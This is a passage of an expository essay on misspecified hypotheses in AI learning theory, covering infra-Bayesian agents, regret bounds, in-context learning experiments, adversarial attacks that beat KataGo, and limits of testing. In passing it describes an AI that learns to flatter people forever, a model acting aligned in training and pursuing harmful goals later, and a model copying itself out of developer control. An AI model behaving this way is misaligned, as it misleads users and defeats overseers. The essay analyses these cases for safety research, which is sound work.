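The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and plans for the worse of the two possibilities. *Greedy* agents take the action with the highest estimated value. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true.

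| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Agent's prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
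| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than either Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it typically spends 99 of its 100 rounds on the worse arm. This is a large loss, but small compared with a 65 percent chance of catastrophe.

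We can learn little about non-realizability from these numbers, however, because both kinds of agent consider every world in the experiment. Even the Bayesian with the wrong prior gives the truth a probability of 1 percent, so its problem is a bad prior in a realizable setting. Over 100 rounds, always pulling the arm with the higher reward loses 960 in a risky world, and avoiding it loses 40 in a safe one. A Bayesian that knew which arm had the higher reward would therefore avoid it if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4 percent. The experiment mainly shows that worst-case planning protects an agent whose designers would otherwise have set that probability far below 4 percent.

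Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem with payoffs of $10 and $1 instead of $1 million and $1,000. Their agent took one box whenever the predictor was right more than 55 percent of the time, which is the best policy. But they had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They note that their regret bounds are still linear, which means the agent may keep losing a fixed amount every round.

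### The hot stove

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. A true law is always available, because "anything can happen" is true of every world, but that law guarantees almost nothing. A useful guarantee requires a law that is both true and informative.

The 010101... failure shows what can happen without one. Suppose the agent's class contains only infra-bandits, each 1 brings a loss of 10, and a flawed policy plays Y for as long as the observations alternate. If a law lets Murphy make a 1 almost certain in every round, he would rather always show 1s than alternate. If it doesn't, he can't keep alternating for long. The flaw therefore adds almost no loss under any law in the class. In a world that does alternate, the agent loses 6 per round when it could have lost 5. The only infra-bandit law this world is certain to obey is the one that permits everything,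 which guarantees only that the loss is at most 10.

Matolcsi illustrates the same problem with a story. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and it expects Murphy to make everything else as bad as possible. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, as it expected. Then the rain stops. The agent suspects a trick to get it to touch the stove, so it doesn't touch it. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than an unburnt hand, so they can't just be bait. None of the agent's laws explains so much luck, and it has no plan for this situation, so it might as well touch the stove to celebrate.

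One possible repair is a law such as "the stove always burns, and everything else costs me at most c on average". Matolcsi doubts that this works, because the law has to specify the averaging period. A law that at least 35 of every 100 observations will be good eventually fails in a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck. Averaging over the agent's whole life would avoid this, but then the law depends on how long the agent lives, and the definition of learning no longer works. For example, the law might be that the stove can burn the agent in at most half the rounds of its life, and that after that many burns it turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life burning its hand.

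Kosoy accepts that low infra-Bayesian regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, but thinks a natural learning algorithm wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm would pick a law that fits what it has seen and follow a sensible policy for that law, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. She also suggests that the behaviour may be partly unavoidable, because under a rich enough set of hypotheses touching the stove might always help somehow, so an agent has to keep checking occasionally.

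Matolcsi grants that every agent must explore, but it is odd that a change in the weather can remove a guarantee about stoves that the agent had already earned. I also find it hard to see this as mere exploration, because the bound would allow the agent to touch the stove every day as long as it stayed lucky.

False promises can also deceive an infra-Bayesian agent. Its prior might favour laws that force Murphy to announce a reward in Morse code and then deliver it, while no other likely law requires any messages. When a message appears, the agent reasons that an unconstrained Murphy would have shown it something worse, so a law probably forces Murphy to keep the promise. This prior is as contrived as the deceived Bayesian's prior, and a preference for simple laws might prevent both failures.

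### Are useful laws simple enough?

Matolcsi concluded in 2023 that the guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments were "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. The main doubt was whether laws could be detailed enough to explain nearly all of an agent's good luck and still simple enough to fit inside the agent. Matolcsi suspects that laws good enough for the real world would be infeasibly detailed, which was also the original objection to complete hypotheses.

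In a longer critical review from the same year, Matolcsi found a great many definitions and very few concrete results that improve on AIXI. He advises newcomers interested in these problems to try their own ideas before spending months on the existing mathematics. He praises the treatment of Newcomb-like problems but calls infra-Bayesian physicalism basically a failed framework, because an agent built on it can't rate any experience as worse than nothing. Such an agent would agree to create a hell in return for an ice cream. Kosoy regards this as a serious problem. Her best answer so far is that the agent's resources are probably finite, so building a hell would use up resources that could go to something better.

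Matolcsi gives little credit to theorems that matter only to someone already working within the theory, and puts most of the theory's regret bounds in that group. Kosoy disagrees. She argues that the goal is a mathematical theory of agents, so regret bounds for simple cases may be necessary steps towards it, and that a strong enough bound would be good evidence that an algorithm was close to human-level general intelligence. She is comfortable with a programme that produces no practical applications for a long time.

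An infra-Bayesian agent also assumes the worst only about what its laws leave open. For example, one of its many laws might put a low ceiling on the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds. An agent that learns this law stops planning for a stroke.

The 2025 bounds answer part of Matolcsi's criticism by showing that agents can learn some broad classes of laws at a reasonable rate, but they don't resolve the doubt about detail. To settle that, someone would have to write down a class of laws, show that an agent of realistic size can learn it, and show that some law in it explains most of what happens in a complicated environment. Infra-Bayesianism has made the required assumption weaker, but no one has yet shown how to satisfy it.

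### Paying for the distance to the truth

Another approach keeps complete hypotheses and lets the guarantee get worse as they get further from the truth. An agnostic guarantee for reinforcement learning would have the form

regret after T rounds ≤ o(T) + T × d,

where o(T) is a term that becomes negligible compared with T, and d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis. If some hypothesis is true, d is zero and the ordinary guarantee returns. If d is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent eventually loses at most about 0.01 per round. Kosoy's agenda cites one theorem of roughly this kind, though it measures errors in the predicted value of actions instead of errors in the model of the environment.

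The second term grows with T, so running for more rounds doesn't help. Once d reaches 1, the bound rules nothing out, because no agent can lose more than 1 per round. It can become useless at much smaller values of d. The flattering AI described earlier assumes that its two approval rates add up to one, but they are 0.6 and 0.8. Its closest hypothesis puts them at 0.4 and 0.6, so each is off by 0.2. The bound therefore permits a regret of 0.2 per answer, which is exactly what the AI loses by flattering people forever.

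The usefulness of the bound also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a hypothesis says that an event never happens, but it happens in 1 percent of rounds. If we compare probabilities one round at a time, the hypothesis is off by 0.01. If we compare the probabilities of entire histories, the distance after n rounds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 0.63 after 100 rounds and 0.99996 after 1,000. Comparing entire histories therefore makes the bound uninformative, even though the hypothesis is right in 99 percent of rounds. Comparing single rounds gives a useful bound only if one surprise can't do lasting damage.

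Appel and Kosoy object that bounds of this type usually need a hypothesis that is close to the truth in every state, whereas realistic models tend to be good in some regions and useless in others. A law can describe the good regions exactly and leave the rest unconstrained. But the two approaches are compatible. Kosoy has shown how to turn any ordinary hypothesis into an infra-Bayesian one that lets Murphy choose a different environment but penalizes him for its distance from the original. Learning these hypotheses is then the same as learning the original ones agnostically.

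### Putting the truth back among the hypotheses

Reflective oracles work in the opposite direction. They make the setting realizable again, at least where the trouble comes from other agents.

The agent that always defies a prediction of its next press asks the oracle whether it will press A with probability greater than one half, then presses A only if the answer is "no". Neither "yes" nor "no" can be reliably correct. But if the oracle answers at random with equal odds, the agent presses A with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case. An agent with access to the oracle can therefore have a hypothesis about a world that contains agents like itself.

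Kosoy objects that all the agents must use the same oracle. For example, Alice and Bob might each want to press the same button as the other. An oracle that predicts A for both is consistent, because each will then press A, and an oracle that predicts B for both is consistent for the same reason. If Alice uses the first and Bob uses the second, Alice presses A, Bob presses B, and each is wrong about the other. Neither oracle is defective, so better reasoning wouldn't have helped either agent.

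Two papers from 2025 extend this approach but keep that requirement. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents who reason about that class. Players who use Thompson sampling then approach a Nash equilibrium, even in a game whose rules they must learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, studies agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, and so treat themselves as part of the world. Such agents can form consistent expectations about others that run similar algorithms. This could be useful for several copies of one AI, but people don't run algorithms similar to an AI's, and nobody can redesign them to do so.

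## The objection that deep learning copes with misspecification in practice

The guarantees discussed so far cover idealized agents and small problems, but developers have built AI systems that work well without any such guarantee. A large language model surely doesn't contain an exact description of the world, including its users and its own hardware. Yet it can find a bug in a program written this morning or redraft a letter to a landlord, though nobody listed these tasks in advance. People also get by without a true model of the world. According to the objection, AI systems should fail constantly if false hypotheses are as harmful as Kosoy's argument suggests. Since they don't, non-realizability looks more like a gap in the theory than a practical danger.

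The objection accepts that the guarantee is missing but denies that we need it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make an argument of this kind about programs that learn to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did would be a terrible imitation of one, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. The argument requires the program's model of people to be close, but it doesn't have to be exactly true. Cohen and Hutter apply the argument only to imitation, and they think some other types of AI are worth worrying about.

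Steven Byrnes argues in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* that most reinforcement learning algorithms don't look Bayesian at all, so it isn't obvious that a theory about Bayesian agents with false hypotheses describes them.

### Why a false model can be enough

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its penalty each time is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's. The expected log loss then splits into two parts:

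−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the data, the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is zero only if the two match. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that minimizing log loss is the same as minimizing the divergence, because training can't change the entropy. The target of training is therefore the available model closest to the data, whether or not any available model is true.

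Suppose a sentence continues with "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent of the time. Predicting these true probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.611, which is the entropy in natural logarithms. A model that assigns 60/40 has an expected loss of 0.632, and one that assigns 50/50 has a loss of 0.693. If these are the only two models available, training will favour the 60/40 model, which is wrong but has a loss only about 0.02 higher than that of the true distribution.

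The formula also shows a weakness, because it weights each mistake by how often it comes up in the data. Suppose one kind of situation makes up a millionth of the data, and the model gives the right continuation there a probability of 1 percent when it should give 99 percent. This adds only about 0.0000046 to the average loss. If the tea sentence makes up a thousandth of the data, improving the model's answer from 60/40 to 61/39 lowers the average loss by about 0.000004. In training, that tiny improvement therefore counts nearly as much as fixing an almost total failure in the rare situation.

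### Tasks outside the training prior

Log loss explains why a false model can do well on text like its training text, but not why it would do well on new tasks. Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether this ability extends to tasks that the training data left out.

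Raventós and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The transformer was given up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random inputs and a target, and had to predict the next target. To produce each target, the researchers multiplied each input by the matching hidden number, added up the results and added some noise. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution, trained the transformer on those alone, and then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

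They compared it with two Bayesians. The narrow one has a prior that covers only the training tasks. It achieves the lowest possible training loss, but it gives every new task a probability of zero, which makes the test non-realizable for it. The broad one has a prior spread over all possible tasks, and its predictions are those of ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

Suppose the only hidden number is the slope of a line through the origin. The training tasks have slopes 1 and 3, the new task has slope 2.5, and each example happens to be the point (1, 2.5). With the noise used in the experiment, the narrow Bayesian favours slope 3 over slope 1 by about 55 to one after one example, and more examples only raise those odds. The broad Bayesian estimates the slope at 2.0 after one example and 2.46 after sixteen.

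With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the narrow Bayesian and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards the broad one. The effect of training on more examples of each task changed at a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks. Just below the threshold, more examples pushed the transformer back towards the narrow Bayesian. Above it, more examples moved the transformer closer to the broad one, and it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does, though with a slightly higher training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list, from 8 to 16 to 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

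This is evidence for the objection. An ordinary network succeeded where an ideal Bayesian whose prior matched the training data would have failed. But every new task was linear, had the same noise, and came from the same normal distribution. The transformer acted as if it had a wider hypothesis class than its training required, and the truth was inside that wider class. The experiment didn't test what happens when the truth is outside the wider class too.

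In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by excluding a whole region of tasks from training. Their tasks were directions in ten-dimensional space, and they trained each transformer only on directions within some angle of a fixed one. When that angle was at least about 120 degrees, the transformer did well on every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed one. With noisy data, the angle had to be at least about 135 degrees. By contrast, a Bayesian whose prior covers only the training region can at best choose the direction in that region closest to the true one.

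The excluded region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are close to perpendicular to any given one, so those within 120 degrees make up about 94 percent of the total, and those within 135 degrees more than 99 percent. Still, Goddard and colleagues saw some success outside the training region from 45 degrees upwards, and the directions within 45 degrees are less than 1 percent of the total. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this finding with a proof, in a simplified setting, that varied training tasks let a model handle regions to which its training distribution gives no probability.

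### When more training takes the ability away

Transformers can also lose the ability to handle new tasks as training continues. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the threshold as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Memorizing the training tasks gives a better fit, but the general rule is simpler, and its advantage in simplicity grows with the number of tasks. Longer training gives fit more weight. With an intermediate number of tasks, transformers therefore learn the general rule first and later switch to memorizing.

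Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when this happens in a simple model of text. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is just a list of frequencies for K words. The best rule for a document on an unknown topic is

chance of a word next = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + K).

With two words, this is Laplace's rule of succession, the rule that predicted the coin flips at the start. Transformers learn it early. But once the training words outnumber the roughly D × K frequencies that describe the topics, a transformer starts to learn the particular topics instead. For an ideal learner, the remaining loss compared with full knowledge of the topics is about

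D × (K − 1) / (2 × number of training words).

With 512 topics and 32 words, this comes to about 0.05 per word after 160,000 training words. When Cagnetta and Christensen trained a transformer on 512 topics, its loss on unseen topics fell and then rose as they gave it more documents. A flexible enough network must end up this way if the topics are fixed and the data unlimited, because this minimizes its training loss. In this setting, the network copes with new topics only while its training is, in a sense, unfinished.

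Real text may contain so many tasks that training never gets that far, which would support the objection. But Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks or count them. So we can't use their threshold to predict which new tasks a given language model will handle.

### When actions change the data

Low log loss shows that a model performs well on average on data like the training data, which is enough for many purposes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. For example, someone who asks a model for photo captions can tolerate an occasional bad one.

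However, an agent's actions change the data it receives. The flattering AI described earlier also settled on its closest available model, but its own flattery produced the data that supported its mistake.

A program that learns to drive by copying careful drivers can have a similar problem. Say it drifts towards the kerb in one second out of a thousand. That is an error rate of 0.1 percent on the recordings, but over half an hour the program has an 83 percent chance of drifting at least once. Careful drivers rarely drift, so the recordings may contain no example of how to recover, and the program's low average loss tells us little about what it will do after it drifts.

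Developers can reduce this problem by continuing to train an agent on the situations that its own actions produce. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that such training bounds regret only on average, so single errors can still occur.

### When an opponent looks for errors

Go programs learn from the consequences of their own moves by playing against themselves, and they have become extremely good. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and he needed a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

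Much weaker players have beaten KataGo on equal terms, with a trick. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it could learn KataGo's particular mistakes. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then encircles KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo has many chances to save them but doesn't detect the danger. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary succeeds over 97 percent of the time against KataGo at superhuman settings. The trick also works on other superhuman Go programs, and one of the researchers learned to do it without a computer's help.

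Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting networks could defend against the original adversary. But a retrained adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires. Another adversary used an unrelated attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, to win 91 percent of its games against a network from December 2023.

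The second defence alternated training over nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the defender. The final defender could usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh adversary with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, and it won 81 percent of games against the defender at a superhuman setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer designed for images, and the encircling attack beat that too. These results stop at May 2024, and KataGo has improved since then, so its current networks may be harder to beat.

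KataGo has the exact rules of Go built in, so their complexity isn't the problem. Its training left out other players. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would create. The adversary finds, by trial and error, a simple pattern that one particular learner gets wrong. Legg's recipe for defeating a predictor constructs such a pattern directly. KataGo's excellent average record did not reveal that such a pattern existed.

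### When one mistake is too many

Even when nobody is attacking, an average error rate doesn't show how much harm a single mistake can do. Suppose an agent earns a coin each round but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing the wrong button. If a wrong press loses only that round's coin, the agent loses one coin on average over 10,000 rounds. If a wrong press is a trap, after which the machine never pays again, the same error rate loses the agent about 3,700 coins on average.

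AISI lists medicine and automated AI research among the areas where one error could do substantial harm. In automated AI research, a single error might let a model copy itself out of its developer's control. Some proposed training methods come with a proof that the system will be honest in all but a small share of cases, and AISI asks whether anyone can also limit what the system can do in the remaining cases. It expects such errors to come partly from differences between training and use, and low average loss on the training data gives little assurance against errors with that cause.

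### Kosoy's missing prior

Kosoy doesn't think the success of deep learning counts against her programme. In the comments under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, she claims that the *Bayesian regret* of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, relative to some natural prior, must fall to zero as the agent becomes more patient. Bayesian regret is the agent's average regret when its environment is drawn at random from that prior.

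She says that Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation, certainly satisfies such a bound. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and she admits that we can't prove much about it because we understand deep learning so poorly. She believes that deep reinforcement learning satisfies similar bounds, but that we don't yet know how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret falls.

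If she is right, a network that copes with new tasks is in effect using a good prior, and theorists have to find out which one. The regression experiments fit this view well. The transformer looked non-Bayesian when compared with a Bayesian whose prior was over its training tasks, but it closely matched one with a normal prior over all tasks. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would produce the success they saw outside the training region.

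In simple cases, researchers can now measure a network's implicit prior. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict flips of coins with unknown biases, then gave it an empty prompt and had it generate many long sequences of flips. The share of heads in each sequence is one sample from the transformer's prior over biases. The distribution of these samples was close to the uniform prior used to generate the training data. When the prompt contained 32 flips, 5 of them heads, the samples closely followed the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes, with an average bias of about 0.18. The method requires data whose order doesn't matter, or matters only in limited ways, such as through which symbol follows which. Ordinary text doesn't meet this requirement, so nobody can yet use the method to find a language model's prior.

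As a reply to the objection, Kosoy's claim relies heavily on the word "natural". Without that word, every algorithm would meet the claim's condition. For example, an agent that always presses A has no regret relative to a prior that is certain pressing B is never rewarded. Until someone specifies which priors are natural, it's hard to see what observation could falsify the claim.

A natural prior could also leave out the real world, and then low average regret under that prior would not guarantee that the agent does well here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about in-context learning, which can be very efficient on familiar families of tasks but inherits the assumptions of its training mixture. So non-realizability is still a problem after Kosoy's reply, because the network's implicit prior may not fit our world.

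Kosoy has therefore answered part of the objection. Deep learning isn't a counterexample to a theory of priors and regret, since such a theory might one day explain it. But she concedes that practice is well ahead of theory, because developers have algorithms that work and theorists can't say in which environments those algorithms will keep working. AISI's agenda asks whether there is a simplicity-based prior for which a computer could work out both the best plan and the regret in a reasonable time, and lists this among the questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

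The concession is less damaging than it sounds. A developer would want a description of the prior before relying on a system in a new setting. Nobody had such a description for KataGo, and somebody found its weakness by training a program to look for it.

### Testing and correcting instead of proving

Someone could accept all of this and still see no need for a proof. Developers can test a system, fix what goes wrong and test it again, as engineers do with most technology. Kosoy's argument is about provable alignment and doesn't rule out this approach. A proof would also rest on assumptions about the real world, and someone would have to test those.

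Testing also relies on assumptions, including that the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system and that there are enough of them. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million actions, we need about three million tests without a failure. Even that failure rate may be too high, because a million copies of an AI each taking ten actions a day would together fail about ten times a day. The calculation is also valid only if the tests are random samples of real use, which they aren't if the world changes or an opponent chooses the situations.

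A fix for one failure must also fix similar ones. In Go this happened only in part. The nine-round defender learned to resist the attacks it had met, and attacking it took more resources when it searched deeply. But its training didn't carry over to new encircling attacks, which people can easily see are the same trick as the old ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified robustness makes models secure, describes the same cycle in other areas of machine learning, where defences against specific attacks seldom resist different ones and an attacker needs only one undefended weakness.

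The system must also behave the same way in tests as in use. AISI warns that a model could act just like an aligned one during training and pursue harmful goals afterwards, in which case we would learn very little from seeing it pass more tests.

Finally, learning from failures only helps if we survive them. KataGo could lose any number of games, and its developers could add the losing positions to its training. If an AI makes an irreversible mistake, its developers may learn exactly what went wrong but have no chance to use the lesson. Testing in a simulation avoids this only to the extent that the simulation resembles the world, and its designers can't include an exact model of the world any more than the AI can.

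## The objection that very large models contain the truth for practical purposes

The largest neural networks have so many adjustable weights that they can represent an enormous range of rules. Someone could argue that the truth, or something nobody could tell apart from it, must be among them. Non-realizability would then be a problem only for small models. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, says something similar about Bayesian predictors, that assuming the hypothesis class contains the truth is "not a serious constraint" if the class is large enough. But the largest class Hutter mentions covers every computable probability distribution, and no computer can average over all of those. Hutter also assumes that the predictor's actions don't affect what happens next.

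The objection conflates three properties that a network may have. It may be able to fit every example in its training data, it may be able to approximate any function, and its training may in effect give the true environment enough prior weight for the network to find it. An agent facing a new situation needs the third property, and the first two don't provide it.

### Fitting the data without finding the truth

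In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how well a network can fit labels that are unrelated to the images. They gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs from ten categories, such as ships and frogs. A standard network with about 1.6 million weights learned all 50,000 labels, but it was right on only 9.78 percent of new photographs, no better than guessing. When the same network was trained the same way on the real labels, it again fitted the training photographs perfectly, but it was right on 85.75 percent of new ones. Another network learned 95 percent of the random labels on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

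Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels, real or nonsensical, on n examples, where each example is a list of d numbers. For the 50,000 photographs, that comes to 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights. The construction arranges the examples along a line and bends the network's output just before each one, so that the output can change slope to match each label.

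These results don't show that big networks contain the truth, because fitting 50,000 photographs doesn't determine what a network does with the next one. In the random-label experiment, the true rule is that every label has a 10 percent chance whatever the photograph shows. The network can represent this rule exactly, because it gives every category the same probability if its final weights are all zero. The setting is therefore realizable, yet training doesn't settle on the true rule, because the network can also memorize the labels, which fits the training data better. The experiment demonstrates capacity, the ability to fit whatever data turn up, which a network can have whether or not it contains the truth.

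Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can come as close as we like to any continuous function over a whole bounded region of inputs, not just on a finite sample. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a network of any particular size is large enough.

### A table that contains every rule

A class that contains the truth is easy to write down. Suppose an agent has to predict the next bit from the last n bits, and the true rule is deterministic. The class of all lookup tables with one entry for each of the 2^n possible histories contains that rule.

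With n = 3 there are 8 histories and 2^8 = 256 possible tables. Suppose the agent starts by giving every table equal probability and then sees what follows five of the histories. Eight tables still fit. For each history it hasn't seen, four of them predict a 1 and four predict a 0, so the agent has learned nothing about those histories. Its prior contains a grain of truth, since it gave the true table a probability of 1/256, but the agent can only memorize what follows the histories it has seen.

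Larger tables have the same problem, and the agent will see a smaller share of their entries. A 40-bit history is about five letters of text, and a table of all such histories has about a trillion entries. A table for 300-bit histories would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

### What prior weight buys

We can work out exactly how much a given prior weight is worth. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the probability Q(x) that the agent gives to a sequence of observations x is at least w times its true probability P(x), as in the merging-of-opinions theorem. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

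−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

The left side is the agent's total log loss, and −ln P(x) is the loss of a predictor that used the true hypothesis from the start. The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this proof for whichever hypothesis predicts the sequence best, whether or not it is true.

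A simplicity prior assigns a weight w of about 2^−k to a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe, so ln(1/w) is about 0.69k. Suppose the agent sees ten trillion words of text. If the truth takes 100 bits to describe, the agent's extra loss is at most 69 in total, which is practically nothing per word. Hutter uses the same quantity to bound the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1. Here the bound is 69/0.1², or about 6,900, though these forecasts could come at any time.

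If the truth takes 10^15 bits, the extra loss could be as high as 6.9 × 10^14, or 69 per word. Someone who gave 100,000 words equal probability would lose only 11.5 per word, so the bound is useless. To bring it down to 0.02 per word, about the extra loss from predicting "tea" with 60 percent probability when the truth is 70 percent, the agent would need about 3,500 times as much text. Other methods wouldn't help in general, because Hutter showed in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that no other predictor can have significantly better bounds.

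The figure of 10^15 bits is invented, and an exact description of the world might be much shorter if the laws of physics are simple. But a short program that simulated the whole world would take far too long to run, so an agent on a real computer couldn't use it.

The same calculation shows the problem with the lookup table. If all tables for 40-bit histories are equally likely, identifying the true one takes 2^40 bits, one for each entry. Suppose the agent instead gives half of its prior to 1,000 simple rules, such as "repeat the last bit", and spreads the other half over all the tables. If the truth is one of the simple rules, identifying it now takes about 11 bits, and any other truth takes only one bit more than before. The class hasn't changed, but the agent can now learn a simple rule almost immediately.

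This is a good argument for very broad classes if the prior is well spread and computation is unlimited. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, recommends a class large enough to include the truth, even if this means accepting some permanent prediction error. This is because, for some infinite classes that don't contain the truth, every Bayesian average over the class keeps falling further behind the best member, even though another predictor does almost as well as that member. This doesn't contradict the ln(1/w) bound, because these classes are too large for every member to have positive weight. Ryabko also notes that the theory doesn't provide an algorithm for finding a good average.

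### A coarse truth may be enough

The objection is much stronger if "the truth" means a coarse description of the task. An AI that redrafts a letter to a landlord needs to know roughly what landlords respond to, rather than the position of every atom in the landlord's office. A large network may represent what landlords respond to closely enough.

The loss bound supports this version. Suppose a coarse hypothesis takes a billion bits to describe and has a loss 0.05 per word higher than the exact truth. Over ten trillion words, the agent's extra loss is then at most 0.05007 per word. The bound calculated from the exact truth is 69 per word, and it becomes the better bound only after about 1,400 times as much text.

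Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a similar result for neural networks. They consider a deliberately naive learning method that picks weights at random from all the settings that fit the training data. If a small network explains the data, a large one chosen this way will probably do well on new data too, because it can imitate the small one in a vast number of ways. It can switch off its spare units and set many of the remaining weights to any value. These settings take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit the training data but fail on new data.

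One of their theorems doesn't require realizability. It needs only a small network that is close to the truth on all but a share ε of inputs. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the small network's depth, the large network's error rate is then at most about

W × (w × D / n + ε),

where W and D are the large network's width and depth, w is the small network's width and n is the number of examples. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and a billion examples, an ε of one in a million gives an error rate of about 0.1 percent. But an ε of one in a thousand gives a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. The cost of an imperfect explanation therefore grows with the width of the network, so a bigger network gets a better guarantee only if a better small explanation comes with it. The theorem also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and Madhow and Wang acknowledge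 that their learning rule is unrealistic.

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. When weights vary continuously, no single setting has positive prior weight, so the theory uses the total prior weight of all the settings that are nearly as good as the best one. After n examples, this total is roughly n^−λ, so the extra loss incurred while learning is about λ × ln n instead of ln(1/w). The *learning coefficient* λ is half the number of weights in an ordinary statistical model, but redundancy makes it smaller.

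For example, suppose the data follow a single bell curve and the model is a mixture of two bell curves with three adjustable numbers. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives λ as 3/4 here, where an ordinary model with three adjustable numbers would have 3/2. After a million examples, the total extra loss is about 10 instead of 21. This helps explain how a network can learn quickly even with far more weights than it needs.

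Some of this theory still assumes realizability. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, assume that no function of any kind does better than the network's best setting. One of their theorems, which doesn't need this assumption, shows that at any local minimum, the loss curves upwards in at most 2λ independent directions.

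Watanabe's theory needs only *relatively finite variance*, a condition that is weaker than realizability and can hold without it. Roughly, if a parameter setting's average loss is close to the best setting's, its loss on individual examples must be close too.

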